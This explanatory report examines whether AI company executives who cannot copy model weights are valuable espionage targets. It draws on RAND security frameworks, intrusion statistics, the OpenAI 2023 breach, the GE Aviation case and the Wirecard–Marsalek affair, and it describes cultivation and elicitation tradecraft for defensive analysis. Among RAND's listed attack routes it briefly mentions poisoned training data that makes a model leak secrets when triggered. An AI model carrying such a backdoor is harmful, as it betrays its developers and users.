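# AI company leaders without access to model weights as espionage targets

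## Model weights, restricted access and state espionage

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models of their time. An intelligence service that wants what these companies make or know must choose which people to approach or which devices to break into. An engineer who can copy a model is the obvious choice. The executives, founders and directors who lead a company often cannot copy one, and even the chief executive may lack access. But they know the company's plans, set its security budget, approve exceptions to its rules and negotiate with foreign governments. The argument that such leaders are prime espionage targets starts from this knowledge and authority.

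### Weights and weight access

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers, billions of them or more. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model performs well. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, compared the cost of making weights with the cost of using stolen ones. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

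Theft also ends the developer's control over how the stolen copy is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this when the model runs on somebody else's machines. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly observed that the use of models with published weights is harder to monitor when people run them locally than when they reach them through a website.

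Companies therefore restrict weight access, the technical permission to read or copy the weights. This is practical because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and because most work with a model requires only sending it text and getting text back. RAND suggests, among other measures, letting researchers run any code they like next to the weights while capping how much data they can take out, for example at a gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to copy out a one-terabyte model, and fifty working together would need twenty months. However, RAND advises companies to assume that a much smaller portion of the file would already be useful to a thief.

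RAND also suggested limits on how many people have access. For a company protecting its weights from criminal syndicates and its own disgruntled staff, it proposed at most 100 people with output-capped access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 with the ability to make copies. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or not worth the lost productivity.

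Under rules like these, people get access only if their work requires it, whatever their seniority. A chief executive decides whether to train the next model, a finance chief approves chip purchases, a policy head talks to ministries and a director votes on the budget. None of these tasks requires reading the weights, so giving these leaders access would create more accounts worth stealing without benefiting the company. One of RAND's rules also separates the authority to approve a copy from the ability to make one. Each authorized copy of the full weights needs the consent of several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer.

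It is harder to say how closely companies follow this. RAND's benchmarks describe what a company would need to resist a given attacker, not what companies actually do. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. A founder who still trains models may well have access to the weights too. It is therefore reasonable to expect only that most leaders at a well-run company cannot copy the weights.

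### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Most discussion of AI security takes its terms from the 2024 RAND report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and set out the security level a company would need to resist each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the five classes when it extended the framework from weights to the design know-how behind AI systems.

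| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with some security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | Level 1: likely stops them |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Level 2: likely stops most of them |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, company insiders | Level 3: likely stops them |
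| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | Level 4: likely stops most standard operations |
| 5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Level 5: might plausibly stop most of them |

Class 3 groups insiders with criminal syndicates, although insiders have far less money and expertise. Insiders start inside the company, however, and RAND judged that defending against either group takes a comparable investment.

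Classes 4 and 5 matter most for espionage. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 class 4 operations a year. That estimate seems conservative, because RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Not all of the hundred people in a class 4 operation are hackers. RAND's definition includes specialists in human intelligence (gathering secrets through people, by persuasion, payment, pressure or deception) and in physical operations, along with state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications. With a year and $10 million, such a team could probably get to know one finance chief well.

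Each level includes the protections of the levels below it, but the assurance that they will work weakens toward the top. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for AI data centers, is named after RAND's level 5 and assumes the same adversary. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national program to reach that level.

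These levels single out leaders only from level 4. At level 3, a company runs background checks on all employees and repeats extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Level 4 adds vetting of investors and holders of "other positions of influence", because RAND worried that they might press a company to weaken its security. It also calls for telling staff that if they suspect illegitimate access involving a senior official, they can report it outside the company, for example to the FBI, and how to do so. RAND asks for active protection of executives, and of people who handle sensitive material, only at level 5. A company could therefore meet level 3 after checking its finance chief only once, at hiring, unless it counted the systems that person uses as sensitive. The level 3 rule might not cover outside directors, because they are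 not employees. This order makes sense for a framework meant to stop people from copying the weights, but it is less clearly right for protecting what leaders know and decide.

### Agents, sources and compromised devices

Calling a leader a "target" leaves open what the intelligence service hopes to turn that person into, and there are three quite different possibilities.

A witting agent knowingly serves a foreign intelligence service. The agent may do so for money or out of conviction, fear or attachment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribes, extortion and seduction among the methods used. RAND cites the case of Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who was a witting agent for Cuba.

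An unwitting source gives away information without knowing where it goes. The usual technique is elicitation, which means drawing out information in conversation without revealing the purpose. A director who describes the company's next data center to a man she thinks is an investor may be an unwitting source and never find out.

An attacker who compromises a person's device or account doesn't need a relationship with that person. The attacker can read or send messages while the owner goes on working as before. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began this way. According to RAND, the attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

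Loyalty is a good defense against a leader becoming a witting agent, a weak one against her becoming an unwitting source, and no defense against covert surveillance. A completely loyal chief executive can unwittingly reveal information over dinner while somebody else reads the phone in her bag. The distinction also affects what counts as evidence, because a search limited to executives convicted of spying would find only witting agents.

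Three kinds of company program are relevant here, and they are easy to confuse because the same security department may manage them.

Personnel vetting means investigating a person's history, finances and foreign ties to decide whether to trust them. This can be done once or continuously. An employer may vet people for its own purposes, or a government may do so before granting a security clearance, a decision that someone may receive classified information.

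Executive protection is a company program that guards leaders, their homes and their families, and sometimes their accounts and devices. It treats the leader as the person in danger, so it does not ordinarily include checks on whether the leader can be trusted.

Travel security consists of trip approval, briefings, special travel devices and checks after return. It covers the time a leader spends away from the company's buildings and networks, often in a country whose government controls the border, hotels and telephone system.

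### Are states interested in AI companies?

A company needs most of this only because foreign states are interested in it. The most recent broad figures come from the *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report*, published on June 9 by the American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike (2026). The report found that groups linked to China carried out more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies between April 1, 2025 and March 31, 2026. TechInformed, a technology news site, gave the shares as 58.5 percent for China, 22 percent for North Korea, 14.6 percent for Iran and 4.9 percent for Russia.

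That breakdown excludes a North Korean group that CrowdStrike calls FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, on the grounds that the group's volume of activity would skew the data. Its operatives take remote jobs at technology firms under false identities, and CrowdStrike thinks they do it mainly for the salaries, which go to the regime. By a separate count, the group accounted for 47 percent of all state-sponsored intrusions in which a person was working at the keyboard. The two counts measure different things, so combining them isn't strictly valid, but if they shared a base, including the group would bring China's share closer to 31 percent than 58. Leaving out the salary scheme is defensible when the question is who spies on technology companies to obtain technology, but 58 percent is China's share only after that exclusion.

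The category is also much wider than AI, covering hardware, semiconductors, software, and IT services and consulting. Insurance Journal noted that CrowdStrike did not identify any of the companies attacked. The link to AI is partly an inference from the Chinese government's stated goals. CrowdStrike wrote in its summary that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China. The title of its press release is much less cautious, with the claim that China "steals AI capabilities it can't build". The firm sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the stronger claim. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the report, saying that China opposes hacking and rejects "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity".

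CrowdStrike's sales motive and the embassy's denial are weak reasons to doubt that the intrusions happened. CrowdStrike sees many of them firsthand, and an embassy would presumably deny the charge whether or not it was true. Some support also comes from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which has different interests. According to Insurance Journal, on April 23, 2026, the office accused entities based in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. That accusation concerns AI companies specifically, but it is aimed at entities in China, not necessarily the Chinese state, and distillation requires neither stolen weights nor a source inside the company.

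This evidence makes it hard to doubt that states are interested in what AI companies have, but CrowdStrike's figures provide little evidence of interest in the companies' leaders. The largest China-linked campaign it describes used password spraying, in which attackers try a few likely passwords on many accounts, against more than 340 mostly American organizations. The attackers could easily have tried an executive's account, but because password spraying is indiscriminate, that would be poor evidence that they had singled out the executive.

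## What a spy gains from a leader who cannot copy the weights

The argument that such leaders are prime targets has four premises.

1. Leaders without weight access know things that a foreign intelligence service wants, including some algorithmic insights, release plans, negotiating positions and known gaps in security.
2. They have authority over budgets, security exceptions, hiring and suppliers, and a bad decision on any of these can make the company easier to attack.
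3. Colleagues and outsiders trust requests that appear to come from them.
4. For some of what an intelligence service wants, a leader is at least as good a route as an engineer.

The first three premises show only that leaders have some value to a spy, as do most people with a company account. Whether leaders are "prime" targets depends on the fourth premise, which has the least direct evidence.

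### Algorithmic insights

The knowledge premise is easiest to test for algorithmic insights, because RAND has published a study of how they leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Some insights, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean training data, change how a company trains a model. Others improve a model after its main training or make the finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes the weights, raw data and anything already public.

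A thief who learns an insight has no model to run, as someone who copies weights would, but can apply the insight to every later model. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had learned the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. On that trend, a secret that halved a company's training bill would be worth roughly eight months of the whole field's progress.

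The study lists executives, along with "researchers" and "a wide variety of other personnel", among the people whose minds hold critical knowledge. It also mentions that an insight may appear in slideshows for leadership and that a spy might hide a recording device in executive spaces. These passing remarks show that RAND's researchers had executives in mind, but they don't show how much executives know.

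### How RAND's experts ranked the threats

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the study on July 20, 2026, but much of its evidence comes from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts took part in person, and ten filled in worksheets on their own schedule. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They asked whether each route of attack was feasible for each of the five attacker classes, and whether defenses could counter it. The researchers pooled the yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. Comparing the attack and defense scores helped them see where a draft security level was too weak or too strong.

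The final list has 44 routes in nine categories, and 38 of the routes came from RAND's 2024 report on weights. The six new ones are elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen in person), and poisoned training data that makes a model leak insights in response to a trigger. Only the poisoned data has much to do with AI. The other five exploit what people say, remember or leave in view, and they matter because people can pass on an insight in ways that would never work for a file of weights.

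The expert participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. They saw a major risk in employees who let something slip in casual conversation, in a conference talk or at a social event. They also thought that some routes, including social engineering and former employees, were feasible even for a hobbyist with $1,000, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

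The researchers chose whom to invite to the panel, which had only twenty members. Three had expertise in human intelligence and only one in AI research. Background clearly affected the answers on at least one point. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential. The answers show what informed people worry about, but they don't measure how often spies succeed. The chapter on threats refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing secrets between teams, so readers can't see how far ahead human intelligence came.

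A bigger limitation is that none of the workshop's three central questions concerned leaders. They were what an insight is, who could steal one and which defenses help. The experts' ranking is decent support for the view that people are the weak point, but it gives no reason to rank a finance chief above a researcher as a target.

### The size of a secret

The panel's worry about conversation makes sense once one compares sizes. Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and suppose each takes up two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 megabits per second, copying it takes

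16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds,

or about 18.5 days without a break. The slow connection is an assumption, on the theory that a thief who wants to avoid notice won't use all the bandwidth available. At a gigabit per second, the same copy takes under four and a half hours.

A page of plain text holds about 3,000 characters, or 3 kilobytes. The slow connection carries it in 2.4 milliseconds, and a person can read it aloud in three or four minutes. Limits on outgoing data therefore do little to stop the theft of text. A cap of a gigabyte a month, which would delay a lone thief of weights for decades, would let through more than 300,000 such pages in that month.

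Some insights are too long to pass on in conversation, such as a custom training pipeline that can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Workshop participants thought an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

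### Shallow, stale or unusable knowledge

An engineer will usually know more than a leader about how a technique works. An intelligence service that wants a full training recipe, with its code and settings, would do better to approach the engineer. A research chief may be able to give only the gist, and a finance chief perhaps only the project's name and what it saved.

The gist still has some value. A rival who learns that a method worked at full scale can skip some of the experiments needed to find that out. Knowing what failed is useful too, and the workshop's coding scheme includes "the importance of knowing what does not work". An executive who canceled a project after six months may know little about it except that it failed, but that may be enough to keep a competitor from spending six months on the same idea.

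Technical depth also matters only for technical secrets. Leaders know things that most engineers don't, such as the release date that the executives have just agreed on, the price at which the company would walk away from a data center deal, and which security weakness management has decided to leave unfixed until next year. RAND's study covers only algorithmic insights, so this part of the premise rests on what leaders' jobs involve. Still, it is hard to see how a company could negotiate with a government without somebody knowing what it would accept.

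Compartmentalization, the main defense in the study, may make leaders relatively more attractive targets. It means dividing secrets among teams so that as few people as possible know them all. In one scenario, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on that data. At a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, while at a company with them, she gets a summary of only that relationship. The better this works, the less a spy can learn from any one researcher. But somebody has to choose between the teams' projects, and that person needs to know a little about all of them. Leaders could work from summaries too, which would help, but a summary of every project would still be valuable to a spy.

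Much of this knowledge goes out of date. A release date is worthless to a spy after the release, and some insights give an advantage for only weeks, although others stay valuable for years. A security gap stays useful until the company closes it. Because so much of the information expires, a spy has good reason not to spend much on a single dinner with a leader. This concern applies less to a long friendship or a compromised phone, since either can also supply newer information, such as the next release date.

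Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a stolen technique is also no use to someone who can't apply it. A training recipe requires computing power, data and skilled engineers, though a thief who lacks them might sell the recipe or pass it on. This probably rules out most governments as direct users, but not China's. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models that competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, with about a tenth of the computing power. The $5.6 million it reported covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware well above $500 million. Even if DeepSeek stole nothing, a company like it could use a stolen idea.

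*The New York Times* reported on December 2, 2026 that Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors also threaten American AI companies, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Some might struggle to train a frontier model from a stolen recipe, but they need no chips to profit from knowing a company's negotiating position.

### OpenAI's 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023, a hacker stole design secrets from OpenAI without reaching its models. The hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technologies. The hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprinted a *New York Times* article.

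The *Times* relied on two people familiar with the incident, and other outlets relied on the *Times*, so the coverage amounts to one source. The forum held employees' discussions, so the case isn't evidence of interest in leaders in particular. Leaders became important afterwards, when someone had to decide whom to tell.

OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not tell law enforcement, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. They didn't tell the public either, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no data about users or partners, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The Independent reported that the company also did not consider the incident a threat to national security. The public found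 out in July 2024.

These reasons have some merit, because an announcement would have embarrassed the company without helping any customer. But whether a theft threatens national security depends on who the thief was and what a foreign government might do with the material, and the FBI can probably judge both better than an AI company can. The decision also left the investigation to OpenAI and whomever it chose to involve. There is no sign that anyone improperly influenced the decision, but a handful of people could make it, and an intelligence service hiding its own theft would have a strong interest in what they chose.

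### Budgets and exceptions

Leaders have the final say on many security decisions, including disclosure. Kroll found that the chief executive makes the final decision on the cybersecurity budget at 48 percent of businesses, and 43 percent reported that their executives had a limited understanding of cybersecurity. Kroll sells cybersecurity advice, and its figures cover businesses in general, but senior people probably make the largest security decisions at AI companies too.

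An attacker may not benefit from a refused security budget until years later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the strongest protections, including isolated buildings, staff with security clearances and separate supply chains, can take years to prepare. Suppose a board turns down an isolated research building in 2027 and decides in 2030 that it needs one. Until the building is finished, an attacker can keep attacking researchers' networked computers instead of having to get a person or a device inside. The 2027 vote will not have set off an alarm, and it will be very hard to tell whether a foreign service influenced it or the board just wanted to save money.

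The leading companies currently seem to be spending more on their defenses. Ma (2026) reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has also recruited from American intelligence. Somebody with authority over the budget had to approve these jobs, so the authority that could be used to weaken a company's defenses is being used to strengthen them for now.

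An exception to a security rule takes effect much faster. From level 3 of the study's five security levels, a company bans personal devices from all work on algorithmic insights. If an executive gets permission to read technical briefings on her own tablet, an attacker who wants them can break into the tablet instead of a device that the company encrypts, updates and monitors. The company may never learn of the break-in. The written policy barely changes, because the ban still applies to every other employee. At level 5, the strictest operating rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

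Surveys suggest that many leaders ask for exceptions to security rules, although companies that sell security products paid for all of these surveys. The largest is the *Executive Security Spotlight* (2023) by Ivanti, which sells software for managing and securing work devices. In late 2022, Ivanti surveyed more than 6,500 people in nine countries, including 454 senior executives. Of the top executives, 49 percent said they had asked to bypass at least one security measure in the past year. The report gives no comparable figure for ordinary staff, and the 49 percent covers requests whether or not they were granted.

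Ivanti also found that about 34 percent of the leaders admitted opening files or data they weren't authorized to see. The sample sizes imply that about 12 percent of office workers admitted the same. A leader may therefore have read more than his or her formal access allows.

An older study for MobileIron, a mobile-security company that Ivanti later bought, drew on 300 IT decision-makers and 50 executives. Help Net Security's *C-suite execs often pressure IT teams to make security exceptions for them* reports that top executives were the group most likely to ask for looser mobile security, at 74 percent. Bitdefender's *Executives Bypass Security Protocols* reports, from what appears to be the same study, that 76 percent of executives admitted bypassing security rules. Of those, 47 percent had asked to connect an unsupported device, and 45 percent had tried to avoid multi-factor authentication,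 which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Because the sample included only 50 executives, the 45 percent represents about 17 people.

Replica Cyber's *Trading Safety for Speed* (2026) covers exceptions no matter who asks for them. Replica Cyber, which sells secure environments for risky digital work, says the research company Opinion Matters surveyed 200 American cybersecurity leaders for the project. All of their organizations had granted an exception in the past year, and 33.5 percent had done so informally, by email, chat or word of mouth. A result of 100 percent probably means the question included some very minor exceptions.

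None of these surveys was specifically about AI companies, and every sponsor benefits if executives look careless. However, much of the evidence in the Ivanti and MobileIron studies comes from executives' admissions about themselves, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own rule-breaking. Many leaders probably do ask for exceptions, but any particular rate is much less reliable. Ivanti plausibly suggests that security staff give way because they would otherwise have to enforce the rules against the people who approve their budgets and decide whether they keep their jobs.

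A leader rarely controls a safeguard alone, which limits what a spy gains from the leader's authority. RAND's rule requires joint consent to copy the weights, and the 2026 study calls for multiperson control over the most sensitive insights at level 4. A director has only one vote among several, so corrupting a single leader is a poor way to steal the weights. But these rules mostly govern access, and a two-person rule is weaker than it looks if the second person works for the first. A chief executive can still keep the isolated building off the agenda without anyone else's approval.

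A spy can also approach a leader as a supplier or investor. The 44 routes include front companies that offer consulting, supplies, investment or acquisition talks, as well as investments and grants that look innocent until the giver uses them as leverage. Such offers tend to reach leaders because engineers can't accept them on the company's behalf. Even a loyal leader who takes ordinary care can accept one because the deal looks good.

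### Requests in a leader's name

The third premise is the easiest to defend. If security staff find it hard to refuse a chief executive, a junior accountant will probably find it even harder to refuse a message from the chief executive's account. An attacker may not need the real account, since a convincing impersonation can also work. The leader's loyalty and discretion don't protect against impersonation, because the spy is exploiting only her name. The premise is a good reason to secure leaders' accounts and to check unusual requests through another channel, but it adds little reason to worry about whom leaders socialize with.

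### Leaders compared with engineers

Two cases made public in 2024 suggest that attackers go after ordinary staff. Fortune (2024) reported that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI employees. If anyone had opened the attachments, the group could have taken screenshots and copied data, but OpenAI said its security controls stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. In March 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm.

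Cases like these are a biased sample, because copying files may leave logs that a prosecutor can show a jury, while an indiscreet conversation usually leaves no record. But the same reasoning would explain away a complete lack of evidence, so it can't count in favor of the argument.

Engineers are a much better source than leaders for weights, code and complete recipes. But most engineers can reveal little about release plans or negotiating positions, and they can't refuse a security budget. Premise 4 therefore holds for an intelligence service that wants to know or influence what a company will do next, but not for one that mainly wants to reproduce what the company has already built.

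Leaders are also easier to find. Companies publish the names of their executives and directors, who speak at public events and meet strangers as part of the job. A spy who wants the inventor of a particular training recipe must first learn who that is, which a company can make difficult. In the level 5 scenario that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, even a researcher at the same company doesn't know who works in the other team's compartment.

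## How intelligence services cultivate senior executives

Company leaders are easy to identify, but turning one into a source may take years. Cultivation means building a relationship with a target over time to obtain information or influence. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), an appeals court ruling, describes testimony by James Olson, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, who told a jury that all intelligence services recruit through the same steps, the "recruitment cycle".

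The defendant, Yanjun Xu, was a deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security, which runs the country's foreign intelligence operations. In November 2021 the jury convicted him of conspiring to steal trade secrets from aviation companies and of attempting to steal fan-blade technology from GE Aviation. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the convictions and sentence. The public record of Xu's methods is unusually detailed because investigators seized his messages and one of his targets cooperated with the FBI. The targets named in the ruling were engineers and project managers, so the case is a good guide to how cultivation works but provides little evidence about intelligence services' interest in executives.

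### Choosing and assessing a target

An intelligence service first decides what it wants to know, then identifies the people who know it. *A Sting Operation Lifts the Lid on Chinese Espionage* (2018), by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, suggested that Xu probably listed the people with access to the technology and then considered which would be most receptive. Davis noted that Xu generally chose people with connections to China.

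Xu also had help with the research. In January 2014 he registered Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen studying in Chicago, as an overseas agent, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Xu gave Ji the names of at least nine people in America, and Ji sent back detailed background reports on them.

An intelligence service can do much of its early research on an executive from public sources. Company filings, interviews and conference talks may reveal the executive's career, wealth and colleagues. Debts, grudges and loneliness are harder to see from outside, and the service may need someone close to the executive to learn of them. The executive has almost no chance of noticing this research, but the employer might notice if a colleague reports that a stranger has been asking odd questions about the executive.

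### Making the approach

In March 2017 David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialized in composite fan blades, received a LinkedIn message inviting him to speak at a university in Nanjing. The sender said he ran the university's international exchange office and offered to pay for the travel. Zheng accepted because he could combine the talk with a family visit. He warned that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation.

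The speaking invitation was probably GE's best chance to stop the approach before any harm was done. A company can require staff to report foreign speaking invitations and then check who is paying. Zheng himself had little reason to be suspicious, since engineers do give talks at universities. He met Xu only after arriving in China, and Xu used a false name and claimed to direct a provincial science association.

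Leaders receive invitations like this all the time, and conference programs list where they will be, often months ahead. Many of the strangers they meet also have good reasons to ask about sensitive matters. An investor wants to know what the next model will cost, a government official wants to know what it will be able to do, and a prospective adviser may ask where the company is weak. An engineer would find such questions from an outsider strange, but a finance chief answers them routinely, and she may legitimately answer the first two but reveal a secret when she answers the third.

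A leader has some protection that an engineer lacks. Assistants screen requests, lawyers join important meetings, and a company can verify an investor's identity and source of money before agreeing to meet, so private time with a chief executive is fairly hard to get. An outside director is probably easier to reach, since directors often have other jobs, use their own email accounts and have no company assistant.

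The FBI's recent warnings concern another pretext, the fake consulting firm. Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, said in the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department, FBI Disable 13 Websites* that Chinese intelligence services used such firms' websites to "trick, recruit, or coerce" current and former holders of security clearances. A few thousand dollars for a report won't tempt many chief executives, but a seat on an advisory board or a large investment in their company might.

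### Small favors

After the Nanjing talk, Zheng received $3,500 for his expenses and the presentation, and Xu invited him to come back. The payment was modest and had a plausible reason, and it gave Xu an excuse to stay in touch.

Steptoe, a law firm, summarized an FBI video in which Rozhavsky describes a similar pattern. The supposed client first asks for something harmless, such as a research paper or policy analysis, and later for classified or proprietary information. Each favor makes the next one feel more ordinary. Spies, Lies & Cybercrime, a newsletter by the former FBI operative Eric O'Neill, adds that flattery helps, because the target enjoys hearing that someone has finally recognized his expertise.

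According to Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026), a supposed consulting executive asked a former American diplomat for a 1,000-word brief on policy toward Venezuela. The former diplomat became suspicious because the brief was to draw on conversations with State Department colleagues. A public-policy expert can write 1,000 words from published sources, so the request for colleagues' views was a sign that the client was not a real consultant.

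The other target was a congressional staffer whom a purported Hong Kong consultancy offered money for insights into American policy. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that the staffer's committee let the contact continue to learn about suspected Chinese methods. A company could do the same with the FBI's help, but only if the target tells someone about the contact.

Both stories come from people who noticed the danger, because people who don't notice it can't report it. An intelligence service may also offer a leader favors that look nothing like consulting work, such as introductions to a minister, help with a relative's career or an invitation to a private dinner. Each would be unremarkable on its own, so an employer is more likely to detect a pattern by recording gifts and repeated meetings than by judging each occasion separately.

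### Asking for secrets, or never asking

Xu eventually asked for secrets outright. In January 2018 he asked for design and specification details, and received a two-page GE document with a warning label from Zheng's account. By then Zheng was cooperating with the FBI, and GE had agreed to the release. In February Xu asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer. He then asked Zheng to bring the computer to Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu in April when he came to collect it, carrying $7,000 in envelopes.

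An outright request is the clearest warning a target gets, but it may come too late because the target may already have something to hide. Before his first trip, Zheng had copied five export-controlled GE training files to his personal computer without permission. If the FBI had not intervened, he would have had to confess to that to report Xu. A company that wants people to report even at a late stage must therefore let them do so without ruinous consequences, which is difficult when they have broken the law.

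An intelligence service may do better to use elicitation with a leader, drawing out information without asking for it outright. Most elicitation techniques rely on ordinary social habits, such as correcting mistakes, returning confidences and complaining to someone sympathetic. Suppose a man posing as an investor remarks that the company's next model surely won't be ready before the fall. If the executive replies that he is far too pessimistic, she has told him roughly when it will come out. She hasn't handed over any documents, and she may not remember the exchange a week later.

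RAND's experts worried most about this sort of casual disclosure. The target can notice when someone keeps returning to one subject or asks for more detail than their stated business requires. A colleague in the room is more likely to notice because they aren't busy answering. Comparing notes afterward also helps, particularly if the same visitor has asked several people similar questions.

Payment, pressure and romance are cruder methods. Payment seems least likely to work on rich executives, although a founder whose wealth is all in unsold shares can be short of cash. Pressure might involve an embarrassing secret, or a threat to the executive's relatives or business in the service's home country. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) reported that China has threatened students and employees in the United States to make them help gather information. A romantic partner has a reason to be near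 the target every day and to ask how work is going.

All three also give the target a reason to keep quiet. An executive who has taken money or is having an affair may fear the board more than the foreign service, and fewer people will admit mistakes if the company fires everyone who does. The target's friends or family may notice a change before the employer does, but they usually don't know whom to tell.

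### Jan Marsalek of Wirecard

The closest public example of a long relationship between an intelligence service and a senior executive is that of Jan Marsalek, the former chief operating officer of the German payments company Wirecard. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after it couldn't account for €1.9 billion, and Marsalek fled through Belarus to Russia. Much of the account of his recruitment comes from journalists, and courts have tested only some of what he allegedly did later.

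The Insider's *A most wanted man*, a joint investigation with three German and Austrian news organizations, drew on interviews and leaked emails, chats and travel records. Marsalek began traveling to Russia in 2010 and made more than 60 visits over the next decade. He met Natalia Zlobina when Wirecard's Russian deals were failing. She said she had an investor who could help, and she and Marsalek became lovers. On July 6, 2014, aboard a yacht off Nice, she introduced Stanislav Petlinsky to him as a general from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

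Marsalek and Petlinsky then traveled, celebrated birthdays and went into business together. In 2017 they spent a week in Syria with a senior member of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. Petlinsky later told a reporter that he had fulfilled a dream of Marsalek's with the visit. If The Insider is right, this was cultivation suited to a man who already had money and wanted adventure and important friends.

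His alleged usefulness to Russia depended heavily on his authority. The Insider reports that in 2019 he told subordinates to compile a database of customers from major international companies, supposedly for Germany's foreign intelligence service, which had never asked for it. As chief operating officer, he could order others to copy the data instead of doing it himself. The journalists do not establish who received the database, so espionage is only suspected here.

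*A Window Into the Moscow Life of Wirecard's Jan Marsalek* (Diehl, Dobrokhotov and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 interview in which Petlinsky denied the central claim, saying that Russian intelligence had never recruited Marsalek. The Insider also couldn't determine whether Zlobina worked for the Russian services before she met Marsalek or only afterward. If it was afterward, the romance may have begun as an ordinary affair. Several people called Marsalek obsessed with spycraft, so he may have been as eager to find spies as they were to find him.

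Two of the journalists, Christo Grozev and Roman Dobrokhotov, were targets of a spy ring that prosecutors say Marsalek directed, so they have a strong personal interest in exposing him. This is a reason for some caution about how they interpret events, but it doesn't discredit the travel records, and a British court has since independently examined part of the evidence.

In the sentencing remarks for *R v Roussev and others*, Hilliard (2025) sentenced six Bulgarians who spied on journalists, dissidents and a US military base. The judge found that the ring's leader took direction from a man using the name Rupert Ticz, an intermediary for Russian intelligence. Prosecutors said Ticz was Marsalek, and the judge attributed Ticz's messages to Marsalek by name, but Marsalek was not on trial and had no chance to answer. The conspiracy began on August 30, 2020, after he had fled, so the case can't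 prove what he was doing while he ran Wirecard's operations.

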